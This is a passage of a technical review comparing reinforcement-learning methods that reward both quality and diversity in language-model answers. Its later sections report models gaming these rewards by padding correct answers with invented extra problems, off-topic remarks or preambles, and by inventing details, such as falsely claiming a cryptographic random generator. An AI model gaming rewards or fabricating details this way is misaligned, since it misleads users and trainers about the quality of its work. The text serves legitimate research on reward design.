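Such questions are probably common in DARLING's training data, because Li and colleagues sampled 10,000 WildChat prompts at random, and most WildChat requests don't have several good answers. Li's team measured performance on the mathematics and coding prompts in the Arena-Hard benchmark, where variety is less useful. The model trained on quality alone won 33.9% of its comparisons, the model trained with a sum won 32.7%, and DARLING won 31.1%. The margins of error are two to three points, so the decline could be chance, but it is in the direction the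 calculation predicts.

*Forty Shades of Blue* also notes that some questions, such as a request for Einstein's birthday, need only one answer. For these, users of MoDA can leave out the numbered role and get the model's ordinary behaviour, which helps if they know in advance which kind of question they are asking. The gate is still needed during training, when the model answers every prompt in its numbered roles.

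### What quality is worth above the threshold

A gate prevents bad answers from earning diversity credit, but it doesn't determine how quality and diversity trade off among the answers that pass. That tradeoff depends on the weight and scale of each score, which differ greatly between MoDA and DivLM.

MoDA's quality reward ranges from $-\mu$ to $\mu$ and is 0 at the threshold. If $\mu$ is 1, the best possible answer earns less than 1 point more for quality than an answer that barely passes. With a diversity weight of 100, a difference of 0.01 in the diversity score is also worth 1 point. The diversity score is half the cosine distance to the nearest neighbour, so this takes a difference of only 0.02 in cosine distance, which a slight rewording could easily produce. Quality therefore acts almost entirely as a pass mark, and the smooth tanh curve matters mainly in groups where few or no answers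 pass.

The large weight also creates a large jump in reward at the threshold. An answer whose cosine distance from its nearest neighbour is 0.2 gets 10 points of diversity credit if its raw quality score is just above the threshold, and none if the score is just below. Reward models often rank pairs of creative texts of similar quality incorrectly, so which of two borderline answers gets the credit may be close to random.

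DivLM gives quality more weight. Its diversity score runs from 0 to 1, and its quality score can only be −1, 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1. If the threshold is above 2/3, a story has to pass all three checks to get diversity credit, so passing stories differ only in their diversity scores. At a threshold of 2/3, a story can fail one check and still get diversity credit. With a diversity score of 0.8, it would get a total reward of 1.47, while a story that passed every check but had a diversity score of 0.4 would get 1.40. The threshold determines whether variety can make up for a fault such as an incomplete ending. Solati Dehkordi and Lampos choose it using a separate set of prompts, aiming to match the lowest quality acceptable for the task.

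Because diversity credit is never negative, a story below DivLM's threshold can't get a higher reward than one above it. Rewards still vary below the threshold, so a story that passes one check out of three gets more than a story that passes none. If every failing story got zero, the model would learn nothing from a group in which all the stories failed.

Solati Dehkordi and Lampos describe the result as a natural curriculum. Early in training many stories fail, so the model mostly learns basic quality from the reward. Diversity begins to count as more stories pass. They wanted to avoid a problem that Yao and colleagues noted in 2025, where the diversity term can raise the reward of an incorrect output. This reasoning supports using a gate, but it doesn't show which threshold to use.

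### Product against sum

Li and colleagues compared multiplying the two scores with adding them by training Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct once with each method. For the sum, they standardized both scores (subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation) and added them with equal weight.

| Measure | Quality alone | Sum | Product (DARLING) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2.0 win rate, corrected for length | 48.74% | 53.17% | 55.15% |
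| AlpacaEval 2.0 win rate, uncorrected | 57.01% | 60.82% | 65.34% |
| Arena-Hard 2.0 win rate, creative writing | 61.1% | 69.2% | 68.8% |
| NoveltyBench Distinct, ten samples | 2.08 | 5.23 | 5.49 |

Both rules beat quality-only training on every measure in the table. Except on the uncorrected AlpacaEval score, the gap between the two rules is smaller than either rule's lead over quality-only training. The product leads the other rule by two points on the corrected AlpacaEval score, but the benchmark has only 805 prompts, so a win rate near 55% has a margin of error of about 3.4 points. The lead is larger before the correction for length, which suggests that some of it comes from longer answers. The two models score almost the same on creative writing.

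The gap in Distinct is 0.26. Not dividing advantages by the group's standard deviation mattered about eight times as much as choosing between multiplying and adding the two scores.

The sum did nearly as well, even though it may also have been at a disadvantage. Li and colleagues removed division by the standard deviation from DARLING's update because it can magnify noise when all the quality scores in a group are close together, and standardizing the scores before adding them could have brought that noise back. The paper doesn't specify whether they standardized within each group or over a larger batch, and they tried only one weight.

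### Changing the weight in a sum

As Cao and colleagues raised the weight in PPR-GDE's sum from zero, the number of clusters among a model's responses increased steadily. Above 0.8, the responses formed over 30% more clusters than with ordinary GRPO. The score for keeping to a character's style hardly changed and stayed above the scores from GRPO and from PPO, an older training algorithm.

The style score is weak evidence that the added variety came with almost no loss of quality, because the score was already near the top of a scale that apparently ends at 5. For the 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, it was 4.97 without the diversity reward and 4.99 with it. A separate score for general response quality fell from 2.81 to 2.60 when Cao and colleagues included the diversity reward, which they take as evidence of a real trade-off.

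Their other results make that less certain. GRPO scored 2.51 on the same measure without any diversity reward. When Cao and colleagues replaced the pairwise comparisons with an ordinary quality score, the model produced an average of 7.67 clusters instead of 2.27. Yet its general quality was 2.72, higher than PPR-GDE's. If diversity were the main reason for the low scores, this model should have scored lowest.

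The same replacement did lower role-play scores, from 4.99 to 4.22 for style and from 4.93 to 4.32 for knowledge of the character. Cao and colleagues conclude that the diversity reward can dominate when no pairwise comparison limits it.

A difference in scale may explain part of this. PPR-GDE gives every loser $-\gamma$ and the shortest winner $+\gamma$, for a fixed $\gamma$, so the gap between them is $2\gamma$ even if the judge only slightly prefers the winner. An unusual loser can beat an ordinary shortest winner only if the diversity weight is above $2\gamma$. The gap is smaller for longer winners. One that is four times as long as the shortest gets $\gamma/4$, so a weight above $1.25\gamma$ is enough. Ordinary quality scores can be much closer together, and the same diversity weight then has a much larger effect.

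DQO's sensitivity to how much of the identity matrix is added is also largely due to scale. So a weight that works for one pair of scores can fail if either score is changed.

### Gate against sum

*Forty Shades of Blue* compares MoDA's gate with ungated sums at three weights. It then tests the models, all based on Qwen3-8B, on seven benchmarks of mathematics, general knowledge and other skills, with and without the numbered roles. The table's last column gives the average cosine distance between answers to the same open-ended prompt.

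| Reward | Accuracy without roles | Accuracy with roles | Mean cosine distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality only | 63.2% | 61.8% | 0.131 |
| Sum, weight 1 | 67.4% | 68.0% | 0.204 |
| Sum, weight 10 | 64.5% | 5.7% | 0.976 |
| Sum, weight 100 | 61.6% | 5.4% | 0.970 |
| Diversity only | 61.1% | 10.7% | 0.993 |
| Gate, weight 100 (MoDA) | 73.2% | 71.6% | 0.257 |

With the ungated sum at a weight of 10, the embeddings of the model's answers in its numbered roles were almost at right angles, as expected of unrelated texts, and accuracy fell below 6%. With the gate, the model kept its accuracy even at a weight of 100. This is good evidence that a gate protects against a weight that is far too high.

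The experiment is weaker evidence that a gate beats a well-chosen sum. A diversity weight of 10 was probably too high. If $\mu$ is 1, giving up quality completely lowers the reward by at most 2 points. Replacing a near-copy with an unrelated text raises the diversity score from about 0 to 0.5, which adds 5 points at a weight of 10 but only half a point at a weight of 1. The gain in diversity equals the largest possible loss in quality at a weight of about 4. A weight of 2 or 3 might have produced more variety than a weight of 1 without ruining the answers, but the experiment didn't include either.

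Even the sum with a weight of 1 came fairly close to the gate. It was 3.6 points less accurate with roles, and its mean cosine distance was 0.204, compared with 0.257 for the gate. The models in this comparison trained for two passes through the data, while the main MoDA model trained for four. MoDA's accuracy without roles in this comparison, 73.2%, is identical to the main model's, but its cosine distance is far below the main model's 0.482. The accuracy and the distance in that row may therefore come from different versions of MoDA, so longer training may also explain part of the difference in accuracy.

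*Forty Shades of Blue* also argues that the gate makes the reward less sensitive to the choice of weight. This is plausible. Diversity already outweighs quality among passing answers at a weight of 100, and MoDA's update rescales the rewards in each group, so a weight of 1,000 would have nearly the same effect. But the paper tests the gate at only one weight. It also doesn't report how the results change with a stricter or looser threshold, a setting that the gate makes important.

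Neither experiment compares all three rules with the same quality score, and neither gives a clear reason to prefer a product to a sum. For prompts that mix open questions with factual ones, a gate is the best choice on present evidence, mainly because it can exclude a wrong answer no matter how rare it is. A product needs a quality score that is always positive but close to zero for bad answers, which a sigmoid can provide if its threshold suits the reward model. A sum needs a new weight whenever the trainer changes either score.

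## How the joint score changes the model

GRPO compares each joint reward with the rest of the group before using it. The four wallet answers had products of 0.60, 0.53, 0.70 and 0.20, which average 0.51. DARLING subtracts this average from each product to get the advantages.

| Answer | Quality | Advantage from quality alone | Product | Advantage from the product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon, with a reason | 0.9 | +0.25 | 0.60 | +0.09 |
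| Amazon, no reason | 0.8 | +0.15 | 0.53 | +0.02 |
| Leather shop | 0.7 | +0.05 | 0.70 | +0.19 |
| Soup recipe | 0.2 | −0.45 | 0.20 | −0.31 |

The leather shop's advantage nearly quadruples, while the combined advantage of the two Amazon answers falls from 0.40 to 0.12. The model still becomes slightly more likely to name Amazon, even though half the group already does, because the soup recipe lowers the average. Without the soup, the Amazon answers would have advantages of −0.07 and −0.12 and the leather shop +0.18, so one bad answer can keep repetition among the others from being penalized.

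The model learns about rare answers in large but infrequent steps. If it names a leather shop 1% of the time and Amazon otherwise, about 92% of its groups of eight contain only Amazon, and it learns nothing from them. When the shop appears once in a group, with the same qualities of 0.7 for the shop and 0.8 for Amazon, the shop's advantage is +0.51, against −0.07 for each of the seven Amazon answers.

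### Dividing by the standard deviation

Ordinary GRPO also divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, as do MoDA, DGRPO and creative priming. DARLING leaves this step out. Li and colleagues justify the change by splitting the reward for an answer into its true utility $f_i$ and an error $\varepsilon_i$ with variance $\tau^2$:

$$r_i = f_i + \varepsilon_i, \qquad \sigma_r^2 \approx \text{Var}(f) + \tau^2$$

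Here $\sigma_r$ is the group's standard deviation. Dividing by it gives every group's advantages the same spread, whether the differences in reward come from real differences in utility or from errors.

Suppose four answers name four different shops, all with a true utility of 0.80, and the reward model scores them 0.81, 0.80, 0.80 and 0.79. Each answer's diversity score is 1, so the products equal the quality scores. Without dividing by the standard deviation, the advantages are +0.01, 0, 0 and −0.01, which are tiny next to the soup recipe's −0.31. The standard deviation is only 0.007, so dividing by it turns them into +1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41. In the original wallet group, division gives the leather shop +1.02 and the soup recipe −1.64, so an answer scored 0.01 too high is now reinforced more strongly than the leather shop.

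Division changes how much each group counts relative to the others in the batch, but not the order of the answers within a group or the ratios between their advantages. This does little harm when a verifier supplies the rewards, because every difference in reward then reflects a real difference between right and wrong answers. Li and colleagues found that division made little difference in mathematics.

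Joint rewards may be especially vulnerable to this effect. Once a group is varied, its diversity scores are nearly equal and only small differences in quality remain. Division magnifies those differences, which teaches the model to favour one of several equally good answers. That could explain why leaving out the division increased variety far more in DARLING than in quality-only training.

Leaving out division does not correct errors in the diversity score. If the score averages pairwise labels in a group of eight, one wrong label changes the scores of both answers in that pair by 1/7. At a quality of 0.8, each answer's joint reward changes by 0.11, eleven times the reward model's error in the example.

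### Averaging over tokens

DARLING also changes how much each answer counts in the update. In the version of GRPO that Li and colleagues started from, the update averages over the tokens in each answer and then over the answers. If $|y_i|$ is the length of answer $i$ in tokens, each of its tokens gets a weight of

$$\frac{A_i}{n\,|y_i|}$$

DARLING averages over all the tokens in the group at once, so the weight becomes

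$$\frac{A_i}{\sum_j |y_j|}$$

Suppose a group includes two poor answers with the same negative advantage, one of 100 tokens and one of 400. Under the first formula, the penalty on each token of the longer answer is a quarter of that on each token of the shorter one, so padding a poor answer reduces its penalty per token. Under the second formula, every token of both answers gets the same penalty. Li and colleagues made the change because of the first formula's bias towards length.

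However, the new rule gives long answers more influence. A good answer of 400 tokens contributes four times as much to the update as an equally good one of 100. For the wallet question, a paragraph recommending Fossil would contribute far more than the single word "Amazon". This extra influence can't explain why DARLING did better than quality-only training, because Li and colleagues averaged over tokens in both.

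### Credit for an answer's effect on the others

An answer also affects the rewards of other answers in its group. When the model writes one more Amazon answer, the diversity score of every other Amazon answer in the group falls. DARLING's per-answer reward does not account for this effect.

The cost is easy to calculate under the same idealised assumptions as before, with no classifier errors and no KL penalty. This calculation doesn't come from any of the papers either. If a share $p$ of the model's answers belongs to a cluster of quality $q$, an answer from that cluster earns $q(1-p)$ on average. It also lowers the diversity score of each of its duplicates by $1/(n-1)$. A group contains $(n-1)p$ duplicates on average, so together they lose $qp$. The answer's full contribution to the group is therefore

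$$q(1-p) - qp = q(1-2p)$$

Counting an answer's effect on other answers doubles the penalty for repetition. The group's average product is highest when $q(1-2p)$ is equal across all surviving clusters. When Amazon, the leather shop and the shoe shop have qualities of 1.0, 0.8 and 0.4, the two kinds of credit lead to different models.

| Credit | Amazon | Leather shop | Shoe shop | Average quality | Average product |
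|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| For each answer's own product | 0.56 | 0.44 | 0 | 0.91 | 0.44 |
| For the group's average product | 0.39 | 0.37 | 0.24 | 0.78 | 0.50 |

A higher joint score for the group isn't necessarily better for the people who read the answers. The second model has a higher average product, but it sends almost a quarter of shoppers to a shoe shop with a small shelf of wallets.

Group credit is even worse for questions with one right answer. In the example about the capital of France, Paris has a quality of 0.9 and Lyon 0.2. If the model says Paris with probability $p$ and Lyon otherwise, the group's average product is

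$$0.9\,p(1-p) + 0.2\,(1-p)p = 1.1\,p(1-p)$$

This is highest when $p$ is one half, whatever the two quality scores are. A model trained to maximise it would name Lyon half the time, compared with 18% under DARLING's per-answer credit. The soup recipe would benefit too. The wallet group's products add up to 2.03 with the soup and 1.55 without it, so the soup contributes 0.48, although its own product is only 0.20. The better Amazon answer contributes 0.33. The per-answer product ignores an answer's effect on the others, so it favours safer answers than the joint score does.

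When the joint score is a sum of quality and diversity, group credit has the same effect as doubling the diversity weight, which a trainer can do anyway. A product has no diversity weight that the trainer could reduce if group credit makes diversity count too much.

Subtracting the group's average adds a small bias towards repetition. An extra Amazon answer lowers the other Amazon answers' rewards, which lowers the average its own reward is compared with. With eight answers per group, this changes the shares at which training settles only from 56% and 44% to 57% and 43%. In a group of two, the answers always have equal diversity scores, so training on the product can't favour the rarer one.

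### DQO's leave-one-out credit

DQO scores the whole group from the start. Leaving aside the KL penalty, its objective for $k$ answers is the sum of their quality scores plus a weighted measure of volume:

$$\sum_{i=1}^{k} r(x, y_i) + \alpha \log \det L(y_1, \dots, y_k)$$

In the basic gradient of this objective, every answer gets its own quality score plus the same diversity term. That term gives little information about how much each answer contributed to the diversity, and subtracting the group's average, as GRPO does, would cancel it completely.

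Chen and colleagues therefore replace it with a leave-one-out term, which compares the whole group with the group minus answer $i$:

$$\alpha \log \frac{\det(L(y_1, \dots, y_k) + I)}{\det(L(y_{-i}) + I)}$$

Here $y_{-i}$ stands for the other answers. Suppose three answers have identical embeddings and a fourth has an embedding at right angles to theirs. The group's score is 2.08. Removing the fourth answer lowers it by 0.69, while removing one of the other three lowers it by 0.29, so the unusual answer gets more than twice as much diversity credit as each of the others.

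The basic and leave-one-out gradients have the same average if both include the identity matrix. The leave-one-out version subtracts a quantity that doesn't depend on answer $i$, which makes the estimate less noisy without biasing it.

Chen and colleagues prove that the leave-one-out term, before multiplying by $\alpha$, lies between 0 and $\log(1+k)$, which is 1.61 for four answers and 2.20 for eight. A standard inequality for determinants gives a tighter upper limit of $\log 2$, or 0.69, for a group of any size, because adding an answer can at most double $\det(L + I)$. It doubles when the new answer's embedding is at right angles to all the others. With four answers, the smallest value is 0.22, for an answer identical to the other three. The diversity credit in a group of four can therefore vary by at most $0.47\alpha$, which helps keep training stable.

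Another way to reward a set of answers is to train the model to write them all in one response. *Forty Shades of Blue* mentions a method that does this, Multi-answer RL (Puri et al., 2026). The reward can then cover the whole list, and the model can take its earlier answers into account as it writes the next one.

### MoDA's numbered roles

DARLING and DQO make the model's ordinary answers more varied, even for someone who wants only the most reliable one. MoDA tries to avoid this by tying variety to its six numbered roles, which are set in the system prompt (the instructions that come before a user's message). A number implies less about what a role should write than a persona such as "a patient educator" would.

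With roles, the model can give varied answers without relying on chance. Suppose there are six equally good shops. A model without roles that picks each with equal probability would name only about four different shops in six answers, because some would repeat. With roles, the model could learn to name Amazon as role 1, Fossil as role 2 and so on, and cover all six every time.

The reward doesn't assign shops to roles. If roles 1 and 2 both produce the same Amazon answer, both get a diversity score of 0, so the reward doesn't favor changing one over the other. They begin to separate when one happens to produce Fossil. If that answer passes the quality gate, it earns diversity credit, and the update makes Fossil more likely under that role. The update can also affect other roles, since they all use the same weights.

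In an example from *Forty Shades of Blue*, the untrained Qwen3-8B model answered *To Kill a Mockingbird* all six times when asked for a well-received book that often appears on lists of top books. After training, the six roles gave six different books, but four had similar titles: *The Night Fire*, *The Night Circus*, *The Night Tiger* and *The Midnight Library*. The roles may have learned to vary one kind of title rather than to choose independently from acclaimed books.

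Most of MoDA's gain may come from the reward rather than the roles. A version trained with "You are Role 1" for every answer reached an average cosine distance of 0.239, compared with 0.257 for the version with six roles and 0.132 for the untrained model.

*Forty Shades of Blue* claims that leaving out the role "recovers the model's standard behavior", but the training method doesn't guarantee this. Without a role, the model still uses the changed weights. Every answer in training comes with a role, and the KL penalty compares the model with its original only on prompts that include one, so nothing in training directly preserves the model's behaviour when the role is left out.

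The paper measures accuracy when prompts contain no role. Average accuracy rose for every base model, so training changed behaviour without roles, often for the better. But GLM-4-9B fell from 68% to 52% on HellaSwag, a test of common sense. The diversity tests used roles, so they don't show whether answers also become more varied without one. A trainer could limit such changes by including prompts without roles in training and penalizing any change from the original model's behaviour on them.

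### A separate model that writes hints

Creative priming, the method from Albalak and colleagues, uses a separate model to write primers that add variety to the answering model's output. The answering model receives the user's prompt together with a primer. Training changes only the model that writes the primers, so without a primer the answering model behaves exactly as it ordinarily would.

For each prompt, the primer model writes eight primers, and the frozen answering model writes eight answers for each primer. The reward for a primer is the product of six scores, each between 0 and 1.

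| Score | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Creativity of the answers | Each answer's deviation times its quality score, averaged over the primer's eight answers |
| Spread within a primer | Average distance between those eight answers |
| Spread between primers | Average distance from those answers to the answers that the other seven primers produced |
| Primer quality | A language-model judge's rating of the primer on five criteria, such as how specific it is |
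| Variety for the same prompt | Average distance from the other seven primers |
| Variety across prompts | Average distance from primers for other prompts in the batch |

The last score discourages the primer model from using one generic hint everywhere. Because the scores are multiplied, a 10% rise in any of them raises the reward by 10%, and a score of 0 makes the reward 0. GRPO then compares the eight primers' rewards and makes the primers with higher rewards more likely.

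This design makes part of the credit problem easier because all eight answers in a set come from the same primer, so the set's variety score can be assigned to that primer. But training requires 64 sampled answers per prompt, compared with eight for DARLING. In use, the system has to generate a primer as well as an answer. It also can't add knowledge or skill that the answering model lacks.

Albalak and colleagues give an example in which the prompt is about what a time traveller notices first. The answering model's primer included an instruction to focus on an object that shouldn't exist in that era, with a hand-carved wooden tablet glowing with blue light as an example. The model responded with a hand-carved obsidian tablet containing pulsing strands of metal, so much of its idea came from the primer, as well as the method for finding one.

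### Testing the creative paradox

Albalak and colleagues designed creative priming to avoid the creative paradox, in which a model that learns from a successful idea then repeats it. They argue that training should instead reinforce the process that leads to new ideas, since the same process can give a different result each time.

Each update reinforces particular answers, but training can still spread probability across several good ones if the diversity score is based on the current group of answers, because that score falls as an idea becomes common. Rewards for quality or for deviation from a fixed set of answers don't fall in this way, so training on them is more likely to narrow the model's output.

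Separating the two models doesn't remove the paradox either, because training reinforces primers too. If a primer that hints at impossible objects earns a high reward, GRPO makes the primer model more likely to write it again, and more answers will contain impossible objects. The scores for variety between primers and between their answers limit this effect. They are the same general kind of diversity reward that DARLING and DGRPO apply directly to answers.

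In its strictest form, the paradox applies to any system because, as Albalak and colleagues acknowledge, an idea stops being new to a model as soon as the model produces it. Their reference set stayed fixed, so creative priming didn't have to keep producing ideas that differed from the ideas it had already produced.

They also tested the argument by giving DGRPO larger groups. If the argument is right, reinforcing more successful answers shouldn't keep improving creativity. Their measures of creativity peaked at groups of 32 and fell at 64. The paradox would explain this, but so would an imperfect reward. Larger groups give more accurate estimates of the advantages, so training follows the reward more closely, including where it overvalues unusual, lower-quality answers. They tested only DGRPO, so creative priming might have a similar limit.

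Another of their experiments counts against a strong version of the paradox. They took models that DGRPO and DARLING had trained to answer prompts directly, and used them to write primers for the original Qwen3-8B model. They measured the results with the filtered Vendi score, which estimates the effective number of different answers after discarding those that are poor or too close to the original model's. The score was 2.8 with the DGRPO model as primer, 3.2 with the DARLING model, and 1.5 with an untrained primer. Albalak and colleagues take this as evidence for the value of priming itself. But it also suggests that directly reinforcing answers taught the models something general about finding ideas, which they could use in a task they weren't trained for.

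The primer model trained only with Qwen3-8B, but its hints also made answers from several Claude and GPT models more varied. This doesn't establish that it learned general principles of creativity, because any model that follows instructions would give varied answers if each hint contained a different idea.

Freezing the answering model still has practical benefits. The model keeps its skills, and creative priming changed its style less than DGRPO or DARLING did. Testing whether freezing also makes the system more creative would take a more direct comparison. Researchers could train two systems that each write a primer and then an answer, with the same reward and computing power, but freeze the answering model in only one. If the creative paradox is right, the system with the frozen model should produce more good ideas that differ from one another and from the original model's.

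## How models game a diversity reward, and which safeguards work

Chen and colleagues trained a model with DQO on mathematical word problems, one of which asked for the total of some gold and silver coins. The model correctly answered 110, then began a multiple-choice question about the last digit of a sum of powers of 5. The second question was useless to a reader, but it raised the diversity score by making the answer differ from the rest of its group. This is called degenerate novelty. It is a form of reward hacking, which means raising a reward without doing what the reward was meant to encourage.

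### Cases that fool the diversity measure

The coin problem comes from GSM8K, a set of school-level problems with known answers. In this run, Chen and colleagues used an outcome reward, which checks only the final answer, so a correct solution earned the full quality reward whatever came after it. Correct solutions to an easy problem resemble one another, so their embeddings are close together. Adding a different tangent after each solution moves the embeddings farther apart.

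Suppose four responses give the same solution and have identical embeddings, and the model then adds a different tangent to each. If each tangent affects the embedding as much as the solution does, and the tangents are unrelated to the solution and to one another, the similarity between any two responses falls from 1 to 0.5. DQO's score for the group rises from 1.61 to 2.47, which closes about three-quarters of the gap to the maximum of 2.77, even though all four responses still give the same solution.

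Chen and colleagues tried to fix this by multiplying the diversity term by the cosine similarity between the prompt and the answer, so that irrelevant text would earn less, but the model still gamed the reward. Given a problem about how long a man called Bobby spends on lunch and breaks, it answered correctly, then made up and solved a new problem about walking Bobby's dog. It also copied the prompt's instruction about how to mark the final answer. An added problem like this can score well on both similarity and diversity because it shares a name and subject with the prompt but differs from the problems added to other answers.

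Li and colleagues saw similar padding on competition mathematics, the other task with checkable answers, when they multiplied the verifier's score of 1 or 0 by the 4-gram score. The model often added text in another language or remarks about the problem's difficulty. In their printed example, it gives its final answer to a geometry problem, then adds text about which step felt "fuzzy", what it has learned and how hard the question would be in a school competition.

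Such remarks contain many phrases that other solutions don't. If a solution has 300 4-grams and half are unique, it scores 0.5. Adding 200 more, of which 190 are unique, raises the score to 340/500, or 0.68.

The model trained with the 4-gram reward solved 22.5% of problems on the first attempt, averaged across four benchmarks, compared with 23.4% for a model trained on correctness alone. Li and colleagues examined its answers after seeing this result, though the gap is small and three of the benchmarks have only 30 problems each. The 4-gram model solved a slightly larger share of problems at least once in 128 attempts (54.5% against 53.4%), so a trainer who tracked only that figure would have seen an improvement.

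DARLING used the same verifier and multiplication, but replaced the 4-gram score with the classifier that detects different solution strategies. The resulting model solved 26.9% of the problems on the first attempt and 61.0% within 128 attempts. Remarks after the answer aren't a new strategy, so they should add little to the diversity score, and Li and colleagues report no padding from the model. So a better diversity measure may be enough to stop this kind of gaming, even when most of the text doesn't affect the quality score.

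When DQO used mean distance to measure diversity, its city recommendations fell into two clusters. This is a milder case of gaming, from a task without checkable answers. The recommendations were real and relevant, but the measure rewarded the distance between the two clusters too heavily.

### Cases that fool the quality score

The remaining cases all come from open-ended tasks. After MoDA training, GLM-4-9B's quality score on NoveltyBench fell from 4.14 to 2.74, which led to the discovery that the model had learned to add needless preambles. *Forty Shades of Blue* attributes this habit to the reward model. Removing the preambles recovered only about 40% of the loss, so something else must also have made the answers worse.

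The long, heavily formatted answers that Albalak and colleagues got from their DARLING model are probably also examples of gaming. DGRPO's terse answers are harder to call gaming, because one line can be a good reply to a question about what a time traveller notices first.

Models can produce text in the wrong language even without a diversity reward. Motwani and colleagues found non-English fragments in stories by models they had trained only on a judge's comparisons. A trainer who sees a model switch languages therefore needs a comparison run without the diversity reward to tell which score is responsible.

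Models can also game the quality scores used for evaluation. Li and colleagues rely mainly on the Distinct metric when reporting NoveltyBench results, partly because they consider the benchmark's reward model vulnerable to hacking.

### Answers that may fool both scores

In DARLING's wallet example, the trained Llama model named Bellroy twice, praising the card slots and a three-year warranty in one answer and the range of styles and the detail about tanning in the other. The user hadn't asked for reasons, but the trained model included a short sales pitch in every answer, while the untrained model replied with a single word each time.

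Both scores could have encouraged these pitches. DARLING's classifier doesn't receive the prompt, so it can't take into account that the user didn't want reasons. In a group of eight, the two Bellroy answers each gain 1/7 in diversity if the classifier treats them as different. A model could recommend one shop eight times for eight different reasons and get the maximum diversity score. The reward model does receive the prompt, but reward models often give longer answers higher scores.

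The trained model didn't go that far, since it named three shops across four answers, which is a real improvement on naming Amazon every time. The published example has no answers from a model trained on quality alone, so we can't tell from it which score led to the sales pitches.

In a more worrying example from Li and colleagues, the models were asked to pick a number between 1 and 100. The untrained model chose 53 four times. The trained model chose 53, 73, 67 and 53, and three of its answers included the claim that the number came from a cryptographically strong random number generator, which a language model that is only writing text does not have. When asked for a random animal, the trained model named the quokka twice, with different facts each time. Li and colleagues present these varied explanations as a strength, but inventing details is an easy way to make a repeated answer look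 new, and neither score directly tests whether the details are true.

The quality score can also miss a broken instruction. Li and colleagues print an excerpt from a story by DARLING's 8-billion-parameter model and praise its metaphors, but the excerpt is in the third person, and the prompt asked for first-person narration. A much larger Llama model without DARLING training kept to the first person. One excerpt can't show how often this happens or whether the diversity reward caused it.

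MoDA's results suggest a larger problem in the thinking version, which writes hidden reasoning before each answer. The table gives the quality score and the mean cosine distance between answers on NoveltyBench, before and after training.

| Base model | Distance before | Distance after | Quality before | Quality after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.224 | 0.470 | 4.58 | 5.47 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.312 | 0.392 | 4.80 | 6.17 |
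| GLM-4-9B | 0.408 | 0.521 | 4.14 | 2.70 |
| Qwen3-8B with thinking | 0.258 | 0.800 | 4.90 | 3.39 |

Quality rose in two cases and fell in the two where the trained model's answers were farthest apart. On another set of open-ended prompts, the distance between the thinking model's answers reached 0.909. Jiang and colleagues reported similarities between answers to unrelated queries that correspond to distances of 0.8 to 0.9. The comparison is rough because different embedding models give different distances, but it suggests that the thinking model's answers to one question are about as far apart as answers to unrelated questions.

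This happened despite MoDA's quality gate. Either many answers no longer passed the gate by the end of training, or the gate's reward model gave passing scores to answers that the benchmark's scorer rated poorly. The paper does not directly measure answer quality on the prompts where the distance reached 0.909. It uses accuracy on general benchmarks instead, measured without the numbered roles that produce the varied answers.

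### When multiplication prevents degenerate novelty

Multiplying quality by diversity looks like a defence against nonsense, because an answer with a quality score near zero earns almost nothing however unusual it is. But the defence works only if the quality score falls far enough when the answer gets worse. Suppose that adding text to an answer changes its quality from $q$ to $q'$ and its diversity from $D$ to $D'$. If all four scores are positive, the addition raises the joint reward whenever

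$$\frac{q'}{q} > \frac{D}{D'}$$

If a verifier checks only the final answer, $q'$ equals $q$, and any gain in diversity raises the reward. Even if the quality score covers the whole text, the padding that raised the 4-gram score from 0.5 to 0.68 would still raise the reward unless it lowered quality by more than 26%.

The protection is weakest where answers are most repetitive. If six of eight wallet answers recommend Amazon, each of those six has a diversity score of 2/7. Suppose one of them adds a soup recipe, and the classifier judges it different from all seven others. Its diversity score rises to 1, so the recipe raises its reward unless it cuts the quality score by more than 71%. If all eight recommend Amazon, the diversity score starts at 0, so adding the recipe raises the reward as long as the quality score stays above 0.

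The experiments with 4-grams fit this account. On open-ended prompts, where a reward model scored the whole answer, GPT-4o rated the 4-gram model about as highly as DARLING, and Li and colleagues report no padding. They do report padding on mathematics, where the verifier checked only the final answer. Both experiments used the same diversity measure and multiplied it by the quality reward. But padding was also easier on mathematics because answers could run to 8,192 tokens instead of 1,024 and training had no KL penalty.

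Using a reward model doesn't guarantee quality either. *Forty Shades of Blue* retrained DARLING on Qwen3-8B and tested it on PreScience, where a model reads about earlier research and proposes the title and abstract of a new paper. After training on the prompts used for MoDA, the mean distance between proposals rose from 0.155 to 0.541, but their quality score fell from 4.25 to 2.33. After training on the kind of prompts DARLING used, distance rose only to 0.192 and quality fell slightly, to 4.03. It's unclear from the scores alone whether the model was gaming the reward or had lost skill in general, but in the first run, multiplying the diversity and quality rewards clearly failed to preserve quality on this task.

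### Scoring the whole answer

The most direct remedy for padding is a quality score that covers all of the text. When Chen and colleagues replaced the outcome reward with a reward model, they no longer saw the irrelevant additions. They consider the need for a reward model a limitation, because many reasoning tasks rely on outcome rewards. A reward model can also incorrectly score a solution that a verifier would grade correctly.

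It can't make up for a diversity term that is too strong. On GSM8K, Chen and colleagues gave diversity a weight of 2 and cut the amount of the identity matrix to a tenth, which lets the diversity term vary much more. The share of distinct 4-grams rose from 0.54 to 0.88, while accuracy on the first attempt fell from 76.7% to 63.5%. The model still solved 91.3% of the problems at least once in ten attempts, compared with 92.7% before the change, so it had mainly become less reliable.

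Trainers who want to keep a verifier could instead remove everything after the final answer before measuring diversity. MoDA similarly removes the hidden reasoning before computing embeddings. Removing the text after the answer would have taken away the reward for the extra problems in the DQO run, though a model might then learn to put its padding before the answer.

A length limit is a less precise safeguard. Chen and colleagues capped GSM8K answers at 256 tokens, but after a short solution the model still had plenty of room to add a second problem.

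### Quality gates and penalties

The quality gate protected MoDA's accuracy at a diversity weight that ruined the ungated version. *Forty Shades of Blue* claims that the gate also prevents language switching and wordiness, but in its own results, quality sometimes dropped when training left out a separate penalty for mixing languages. GLM also wrote preambles even with both the gate and a length penalty. Wordy text will pass the gate if the reward model scores it highly.

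MoDA therefore subtracts three penalties, whether or not the answer passes the gate. The first is for excessive length, and the second is for text in a language that doesn't match the prompt. The third is for formatting faults and any mention of the role number, since "As role 4" would make an answer differ from the others without adding an idea. These penalties cover only tricks the trainer has thought of. They wouldn't catch an invented fact in fluent English or an irrelevant paragraph that stays within the length limit.

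Solati Dehkordi and Lampos similarly use DivLM's fixed score of −1 to discourage trivially short or garbled text. They also chose a fairly lenient gate, which gives diversity credit to a story that passes two of the three quality checks.

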